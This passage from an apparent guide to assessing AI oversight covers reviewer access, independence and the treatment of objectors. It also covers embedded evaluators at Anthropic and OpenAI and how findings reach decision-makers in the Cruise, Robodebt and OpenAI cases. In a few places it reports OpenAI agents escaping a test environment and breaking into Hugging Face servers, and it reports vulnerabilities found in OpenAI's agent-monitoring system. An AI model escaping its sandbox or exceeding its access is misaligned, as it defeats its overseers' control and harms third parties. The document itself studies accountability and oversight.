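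New tests can reveal faults that no document records. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week exercise against the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities. But Redwood's Alex Mallen warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure test results apply to other settings.

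A buyer whose supplier refuses everything beyond documents has to decide without examining the risks in the last three rows.

### Time and expertise

Reviewers also need time to use their access. A committee that considers 12 proposals in a two-hour meeting has 10 minutes for each. If the proposer talks for five of them, six reviewers have 50 seconds each for questions.

Now suppose each file has 60 pages of 400 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer needs 100 minutes to read one, and longer if it is technical. Ten minutes is enough for six pages. Each reviewer would need 20 hours to read all 12 files before the meeting. Assigning two readers to each file reduces this to four files per reviewer, or six hours and 40 minutes. An assessor should ask whether the reviewers have those hours in their schedules. If review is an unpaid addition to a full-time job, most of them have probably read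 only the summary.

Reviewers investigating a serious incident can also run short of time. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site and ended up with six. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

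The three reviewers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team still produced a detailed report, so a short review can be worth having, but the report's readers needed to know how the team had done the analysis.

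Reviewers elsewhere will face the same temptation, because a language model can condense a 60-page file in seconds. A reviewer who reads only the condensed version is back at the first level of access, even if the policy grants more. The assessor can compare a few of these summaries with the full files.

An assessor should also compare the attendance list with the skills each proposal required. If only one member of a nine-person committee can interpret a model's test results, and that member misses a quarter of the meetings, nobody qualified looks at about a quarter of the proposals. With two such members who are absent equally often and independently of each other, the share falls to about one in 16. However, appointing more people can't close every gap. Greenblatt also admitted to lacking good approaches for overseeing many AI agents that work together, which was the subject of the Hugging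 Face investigation.

### Who controls the reviewers

To test independence, an assessor can ask who decides the reviewers' pay and promotions, controls their budget and grants their access. If the head of the product under review does any of these, the reviewers have a reason to be agreeable.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The companies judged teams by a few central measures, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotion depended on those measures and on launches, so time spent on an ethical concern could hold back a career. When the company had set no money aside for new data or a fairness evaluation, ethics staff sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for it from their project budgets.

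Frequent reorganisations weakened the reviewers further. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned. Another participant, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it interfered with a launch. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said fairness issues rarely came up there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

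A separate reporting line, for example to the head of risk, would protect reviewers from some of these pressures, but it could also distance them from the engineers. The ethics staff in these interviews achieved much through good relations with engineers, who may tell less to a reviewer they rarely meet. An organisation can reduce this risk by moving decisions about reviewers' pay and promotion out of the product line while keeping the reviewers seated near the engineers.

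Outside evaluators have similar dependencies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate Anthropic, has closer ties to the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

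Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company depends on it for future access, so it helps to know whether the company has renewed an evaluator's access after a damaging report. OpenAI has done so at least once. It signed a new agreement with METR in November 2026, less than three months after METR reported on the Hugging Face incident.

### What happens to people who object

Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues described personal risk as part of the job. One said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky, because the process made no provision for objecting. Another had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that if a problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to blow the whistle, with no protection. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who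 were often the most committed to the work.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may be missing the people with the most to fear, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The study explains how speaking up can become dangerous, but with this sample it can't show how often companies punish it.

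OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is punishing people for speaking or enforcing a confidentiality rule. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. When their dismissal became public on 1 October 2026, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Mediafax reported that the alleged recipients of the information included an outside review group.

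The three answered with an open letter on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they denied leaking details of OpenAI's new models to the press and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him only orally, and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR.

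Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's inbox, according to Financial Express. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT team to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific reason.

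Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited its rules on sensitive information, and that people must remain able to monitor what advanced models do. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Both could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide.

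OpenAI had already dismissed two other safety researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A third researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company after leaving.

Companies have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and outside evaluators keep secrets too, so reviewers need to know in advance what they may share and with whom. The letter described internal policies that OpenAI was still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. An assessor with access to the company could check whether each rule predated the conduct, whether the company gave its reasons in writing, and whether it allowed an appeal to someone outside the chain of command.

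The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and OpenAI said that critical debate happens there every day. An assessor can roughly check for such an effect by counting recorded concerns. If staff normally record an average of two a month, at random times, a month with none will happen by chance about 14% of the time, and three in a row about once in 400. A long silence after a dismissal would therefore need explaining, though staff may have taken their concerns elsewhere or had fewer of them.

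### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. This went well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the company's models.

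Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide, and announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements. Anthropic's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, press reports, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements. Transluce and Apollo Research evaluate AI models.

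| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, in place by 15 October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
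| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others after OpenAI is involved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models may appear |

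METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the promise. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden content. Anthropic gives other evaluators less favorable terms. It is developing three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where an evaluator does a narrowly defined study and needs approval to publish.

The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that nobody on the assessment teams can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Balesni said that during his last week at the company, after Altman had made his public promise, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access.

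METR's first embedded task at OpenAI covers a single training run, though it is the company's largest to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, analyses how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work and points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

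Limits on what evaluators may publish matter less for their influence inside a company than limits on what they may see. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can press for changes without a public report. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An assessor can use these disclosures to judge how far to trust a favourable report.

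By the end of November 2026, METR's team had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, and METR had published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but Transluce's six weeks with OpenAI had not begun and will run into January 2027. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is meant to include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, which would be the most direct evidence of whether OpenAI's internal reviews have influence.

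### Questions for an assessor

The assessor should put these questions to each reviewer separately, without managers present, and ask for the document or log that supports each answer. Reviewers can describe what access they recently had in practice, while a manager may only describe what the policy grants.

| Question | Answer that would show access to be nominal |
|---|---|
| What did you read before the last decision? | The proposer's slides |
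| Can you use the system and open its logs without asking the product team? | No, the team sends us examples |
| When did you last have a new test run, and who designed it? | Never, or the product team designed it |
| How long was the last file, and how many hours did you have for it? | Sixty pages, and only the ten minutes in the meeting |
| Who on the committee could have found an error in the test results? | Only the person who ran the tests |
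| Which staff can you talk to without permission? | The ones the product team chose |
| Who decides your promotion and your budget? | The head of the product we review |
| What did you ask to see and not get? | We stopped asking |
| What may you tell an outside evaluator, and where is the rule written down? | Nobody has told us |
| What happened to the last person who opposed a launch? | She lost her job, and nobody will say why |

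## Testing whether knowledge of a risk reached the decision-maker

Even reviewers with good access and secure jobs can find a serious fault that the decision-maker never hears about. In the first of the five tests, the assessor checks whether material findings appeared in the decision paper, and in what words. Material findings are facts or concerns about risk that a competent independent reader would say call for a response. The decision paper is the document or briefing on which the decision-maker acts.

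### Tracing findings forward and backward

A forward trace starts from a finding in a test report, a fault ticket, a complaint or a piece of legal advice. The assessor copies the original wording and its date, then looks for every later document that mentions the finding, such as a team summary, an entry in a risk register or a draft of the decision paper. For each document, the assessor notes who wrote it, who received it and when, and how the wording changed. If a later document omits the finding, its author can often explain why.

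In a backward trace, the assessor starts from the decision paper and tries to establish what people elsewhere in the organisation knew on the day of the decision. The assessor searches test results, tickets, complaint logs, messages and legal files up to that date and compares them with the paper.

An assessor needs both a forward and a backward trace. A forward trace can show exactly where a finding was lost, but only for findings the assessor already has. A backward trace can uncover findings that nobody passed on, though it may not explain why. Legal privilege or missing files can leave either trace incomplete.

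Hindsight can bias both, because after an accident almost any old ticket can look like a warning. The assessor should ignore everything dated after the decision. It also helps to have two independent readers who don't know what happened later decide which findings were material.

### A four-point score

The assessor then scores how each material finding appeared in the decision paper. The examples below use the hypothetical sepsis model from the previous section, which caught 90% of all cases but only 26 of 50 cases in children.

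| Score | What the decision paper contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about the finding | "The model detects 90% of sepsis cases." |
| Softened | A version too vague or mild to call for a response | "Performance varies somewhat with age." |
| Stated | The finding, with its size and consequence | "The model missed 24 of the 50 children with sepsis." |
| Stated with a recommendation | The finding and what the reviewers want done | "The model missed 24 of the 50 children with sepsis. Use it only for adults until it passes a new test." |

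If a finding was on page 40 of an appendix, the assessor should note that beside its score, since the decision-maker may never have opened the appendix. The assessor should do the same if the decision-maker is supposed to have heard the finding in conversation, and should look for notes or messages from that day before accepting that the conversation took place.

The assessor shouldn't average the scores. Suppose a paper had 20 material findings to cover, and the assessor scores four as absent, six as softened, seven as stated and three as stated with a recommendation. Half of the findings reached the decision-maker in usable form. But if one of the four absent findings was that the system could injure someone, the other 19 scores don't make up for that omission. It is better to report the count for each score and list the serious findings one by one.

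### How findings get lost

Many findings disappear without anyone deciding to hide them. A test report becomes a team summary, then a department summary, a slide and finally a line in the decision paper, and each author may cut very little. If a finding has an 80% chance of being kept at each of these four steps, its chance of reaching the decision paper is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

Averages can hide a finding even when the full results are available. Whoever writes the sepsis summary might leave out the result for children because 50 cases seem too few to be reliable. With 26 detections in 50 cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate for children probably lies between 38% and 66%. Even 66% is far below the 92% for adults. The small sample is a reason to report the uncertainty, and perhaps to test more children before launch, but not to omit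 the result.

The assessor should check severity ratings separately. If the decision paper lists only faults rated "critical", anyone who can lower a rating to "major" can remove that fault without editing the paper. Ticketing systems often log who changed a rating and when. A downgrade can be justified, for example after engineers have fixed most of the problem. But if downgrades cluster in the week before approval without recorded reasons, the assessor should ask an engineer from another team to rate those faults again.

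People also give warnings only orally, sometimes because they don't want to embarrass a colleague. A backward trace through the files will miss these, so the assessor should ask each specialist what they told someone but never wrote down. Other warnings are in writing but arrive too late. A test report can be finished a week before approval and sent a week after, so the assessor needs the date the decision-maker received each finding.

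### Why the right people in a room may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to have the specialists meet and talk. Psychologists have used hidden-profile experiments to test how well groups use facts that only one member knows. In these experiments, the combined facts favour one option, but each member's share of them favours another.

For example, suppose four reviewers are considering a launch. All four know the same three reasons to go ahead, and each knows one reason to delay that the others don't. If all the reasons carry equal weight, each reviewer alone would favor launching, but together they have four reasons to delay and three to go ahead. They will see that they should delay only if each of them mentions the reason the others don't know.

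In a classic 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Some groups received complete descriptions of the candidates. In the other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Most groups with complete descriptions chose the best candidate, but most of the other groups did not, although their members together had all the necessary facts and were free to share them.

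In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of such experiments. Groups talked far more about information that everyone already had than about information that only one member had. They were also much less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a meeting. A fact known to all six members of a committee then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one member. Members may also have made up their minds before the meeting, in which case several of them would have to change their minds because of a single new fact.

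These experiments simplify real review. The students had nothing at stake and had never worked together, and the researchers chose how to divide the facts. A review committee can read files beforehand and adjourn to find out more, but its members may stay silent to protect their careers. The experiments are good evidence that attendance doesn't ensure that people share what they know, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how often a particular committee fails.

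A committee can reduce the risk by having each member write down, before the meeting, what they know that the others probably don't. An assessor can compare these notes with the minutes and count how many of the points came up. If there are no notes, the assessor can interview each member separately about what they knew and compare their answers with the minutes.

### Cruise, October 2023

More than 100 employees of Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, could have told its regulators the most important fact about an accident. On behalf of the two companies' boards, the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what those employees knew and when, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with California's utilities commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

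At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permit. A backward trace from those meetings finds the dragging in many places:

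- By 2:23 a.m. the company's incident database held a contractor's photographs of a trail of blood on the road.
- At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in the emergency chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. The channel had 77 employees in it.
- At 6:00 a.m. a crisis meeting of more than 100 people discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.
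- At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to the full video, which showed it. The video had been ready since 2:14, but the system sent no notice until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

Cruise employees didn't mention the dragging in any of the three briefings. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions, assuming that officials would understand it without explanation. In the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank, and the Cruise participants agree that the officials did not see all of it clearly. DMV officials believe that Cruise never showed them the full video. Most of the Cruise participants remember playing it, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

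According to notes from the session to prepare for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Two hours later she and Wood joined the session to prepare for the DMV meeting. The talking points for that meeting included a summary of the accident that left out the dragging.

Attending a meeting also didn't mean that someone knew what was discussed there. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, was on the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting, but told the investigators that she briefed the mayor's office without knowing about the dragging. Wood was in the same briefing and did know, but he didn't raise it. Two other employees recalled someone talking about the dragging on the overnight video call, but neither could say who, and only one could give even a rough time. More than 100 employees opened the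 incident database, but its logs couldn't show whether any of them had looked at the photographs.

The written documents are easier to score than the meetings.

| Document or briefing | What it contained about the dragging | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing to senior leaders, 3 October | A chart of the car's movements and the conclusion that it had dragged the woman | Stated |
| One-day report to NHTSA, 3 October | Nothing | Absent |
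| Ten-day report to NHTSA, 10 October | Nothing, and a statement that there were no updates | Absent |
| Written answer to the utilities commission, 19 October | The car tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane | Softened |
| Thirty-day report to NHTSA, 3 November | The car tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward" | Stated |

NHTSA's instructions for the one-day report required details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it to Fenrick and two colleagues for approval. Staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding what the car did next.

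For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and how the woman was. One of them answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and filed the report. Cruise's procedure didn't require anyone to check a conclusion that there was nothing to add.

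The scores cover only the text, and attachments sometimes supplied what it left out. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before it filed the one-day report, and an NHTSA official later told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video. The utilities commission received the video with the written answer of 19 October. The DMV didn't receive a copy until 13 October, and said it had learned of the movement from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

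Inside the company, the finding had reached the people who controlled the fleet. On the afternoon of 3 October, the engineers and safety staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the cars until there was a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data didn't justify grounding them. The finding therefore passes this test for one decision-maker and fails it for another, so an assessor should score each one separately.

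Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and weak coordination. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on intent, but in both, the one-day and ten-day reports left out the dragging.

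### Robodebt

Cruise's failures took place within hours, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme, a legal warning failed to stop a policy for about five years. The scheme used automated calculations to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. It had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

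The fault lay in income averaging. Officials divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, although the payments depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job, averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and was properly claiming benefits. The calculation could then show a debt that the person did not owe.

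The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, examined how this had happened. Its *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations. According to the financial regulator APRA (2024), the commission found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that its way of calculating income broke the Social Security Act.

A forward trace can start with legal advice. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, obtained internal advice that income averaging was unlawful, as InQueensland (2023) reported from the commission's findings. Employees of a separate body, the Department of Human Services, nonetheless developed a plan that relied on averaging. In February 2015 they put the plan to two ministers in a briefing called an Executive Minute, according to the commission's overview, published as Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).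 One of them, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, approved the plan, and a formal proposal went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed".

Part of the legal warning reached Morrison. In a passage reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, the commission found he knew the Department of Social Services had advised that the plan required a change in the law. But the proposal for Cabinet was "a complete reversal of the legal position", with no explanation. The four-point score has no separate mark for a paper that contradicts a finding, so an assessor should score the finding as absent and record the contradiction beside it.

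The commission found that officials had also kept quiet. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent. She knew Morrison wanted to pursue the plan and that the government wouldn't get the savings it wanted without averaging. According to the commission, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, learned of the 2014 advice from an email in March 2017, about two years after the plan went to Cabinet.

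Morrison's part remains in dispute. The New Daily (2023) reported that Commissioner Catherine Holmes accepted his evidence that his department should have advised him of potential legal problems. But *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript* quotes her rejecting as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established, "foundational" practice. In his *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Morrison expressed deep regret for what he called the scheme's unintended consequences, but completely rejected the findings against him and said that clear evidence before the commission contradicted them.

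An assessor can see that a legal requirement in one document is missing from a later one without resolving that dispute. Comparing successive versions of a decision paper is one of the easiest checks. When a stated obstacle disappears, the file should contain the reason, such as new legal advice or a change to the plan. If it doesn't, the assessor should ask who edited the paper and on whose instructions.

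### OpenAI, 2026

At OpenAI, by contrast, a warning did reach senior executives. Months before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, two employees emailed them that staff were not properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times reported these exchanges in September 2026. The article also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next ran a longer version.

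According to the headline, OpenAI ignored the employees, but the reporters write that the executives answered them by citing the schedule. That answer gives a reason for haste without showing whether the monitoring was good enough. If the emails were as clear as the reporters' description of them, the concern counts as stated on the four-point score. The reporters don't mention whether the employees also recommended a particular safeguard.

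OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said that it recognised a need to move faster, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He does not directly address the two emails in the published article. The reporters had seen the emails, but the account of what followed comes from employees who were not authorised to speak publicly. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

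The article describes no procedure that required the executives to record a response to the risk itself, though one may have existed. Pusateri refers to internal channels, but that doesn't show whether a concern sent through them must receive a reasoned reply. It is also unclear whether the emails were in any file that someone used to approve the tests. The article doesn't establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

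A formal channel may not be enough either. In the same article, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, describes a fault that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. His team reported it in September through OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. Wardle said the report languished until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the fault. In a forward trace, the assessor should therefore record what led the company to act on a finding. If it took personal contacts, a similar finding from someone without them might still be unresolved.

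To trace the employees' emails, an assessor inside OpenAI would want the original messages and replies, the names of the recipients, and the approval file for the tests. According to employees, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The warning reached the decision-maker if the emails went to people who could have delayed the tests. Otherwise, the assessor should check whether anyone passed them on.

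## Testing whether the proposal was credibly challenged

In the second test, the assessor checks whether the proposer had to answer objections on their merits. The OpenAI executives who received the two employees' warning answered it by citing the release schedule rather than addressing its merits. US bank regulators have had guidance on this kind of challenge since 2011, because banks rely on models that few people outside the modelling team understand.

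### What bank regulators mean by effective challenge

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version is usually called SR 26-2, after its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst, for example, may correctly identify a flaw in a credit model but be overruled by the head of lending.

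The 2011 guidance had a similar definition but covered influence in more detail. The table takes its wording from the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which reproduces the 2011 text for banks the FDIC supervises.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What challengers need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
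| Where influence comes from | Explicit authority, stature, and support from senior managers | No sources listed |
| Evidence of influence | A pattern of cases in which validation changed a model or its use | None listed |
| Serious faults found in validation | No use, or use under very tight limits, until the bank resolves them | Corrective action may be warranted |
| Use before validation is complete | Record the gap, tell users and senior managers, and add other controls | Possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

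The older guidance is more useful to an assessor because it describes evidence to look for. A bank that claims its reviewers have influence should be able to produce cases in which they changed something. The next test covers how much they changed.

In both versions, the substance of a review matters more than its place on the organisation chart. Under the 2011 text, independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Under the 2026 text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This is a sensible warning against trusting reporting lines alone, but a bank whose reviewers work for the product's owner could quote the same sentence in its own defence. In that case, an assessor should ask for proof of rigour from someone other than the owner.

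### Limits of the guidance

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that explains refusals to customers. The regulators leave the chatbot's controls to the bank's own risk management.

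The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicted that examiners would still ask banks what their effective challenge was for generative and agentic systems. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence". One of the framework's 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge. But the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

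Weak enforcement matters if managers act only under outside pressure. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, describes a habit of waiting until regulators force action on weaknesses that a bank's own staff have already found. An assessor can check for this habit by comparing the dates of the internal finding, the regulator's first question and the fix. If the bank regularly fixes weaknesses within weeks of the regulator's question but years after its own staff found them, the internal challenge had little force.

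### Reading a record for challenge

Minutes often contain the sentence "a full discussion took place", which can be true even if nobody challenged the proposal. The assessor should look for a disputed claim, a request for evidence, a reasoned answer and, if the dispute continues, a referral to someone more senior. The examples below use the hypothetical sepsis model again.

| What to look for | A record without it | A record with it |
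|---|---|---|
| A specific claim in dispute | "Members discussed accuracy." | "The paediatrician disputes that the 90% detection rate holds for children." |
| A request for evidence | "Members sought reassurance." | "She asks for the detection rate in patients under 16." |
| A reasoned answer | "The team is confident in the model." | "The team found 26 of 50 cases and proposes to exclude children." |
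| Unresolved dissent carried upward | "The committee approved the launch." | "She doubts that wards can exclude children reliably. The chair sends both positions to the medical director." |

A good answer can settle an objection at any stage, so an objection that never reached the medical director isn't a sign of failure. The assessor should be more suspicious of an answer that doesn't address the objection. The paediatrician can't learn how many children the model misses from "We will monitor it after launch" or "the supplier has 200 other customers".

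Committees settle many disputes before they meet, so the assessor should read reviewers' comments on drafts and their emails with the product team. A quiet meeting may follow three weeks of hard argument. But a proposer can also arrange for a friendly colleague to ask an easy question. If the answers to every recorded question were already in the slides, the meeting was probably staged.

It also helps to note whether the objectors wanted a stricter or a looser system. The FDIC's guidance observes that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A sales manager will complain about a credit model that turns away good customers, but may not object to one that accepts too many bad ones. If every recorded objection came from someone who wanted a looser system, nobody tested whether the system was safe.

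### Who had to prove what

Many disputes end without conclusive evidence on either side. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody can settle the question.

Suppose a committee will accept a system that fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and the team has run 50 tests without a failure. If reviewers have to prove that the system is too dangerous, they have no evidence to present, and the system launches. But 50 tests are far too few if the team has to prove that the system is safe enough. A system that fails in 1% of cases would pass all 50 tests about 60% of the time, and the results are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The team would need about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

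Two space shuttle disasters show how the burden of proof can shift without anyone announcing it. On the night before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. In 2003, engineers wanted pictures of Columbia in orbit to see whether a piece of foam had damaged its wing. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that these engineers also had to prove there was a danger, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

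The proposer shouldn't always carry the same burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a system will never do harm, and delaying a useful one means going without its benefits. For a tool that sorts meeting notes, it is reasonable to launch unless someone identifies a real problem. For the sepsis model, the hospital should require positive evidence. An assessor should check whether the organisation wrote down its rule and threshold before the dispute began, because a proposer who can choose the standard afterwards will choose one that the system meets.

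### Formal dissent at NASA

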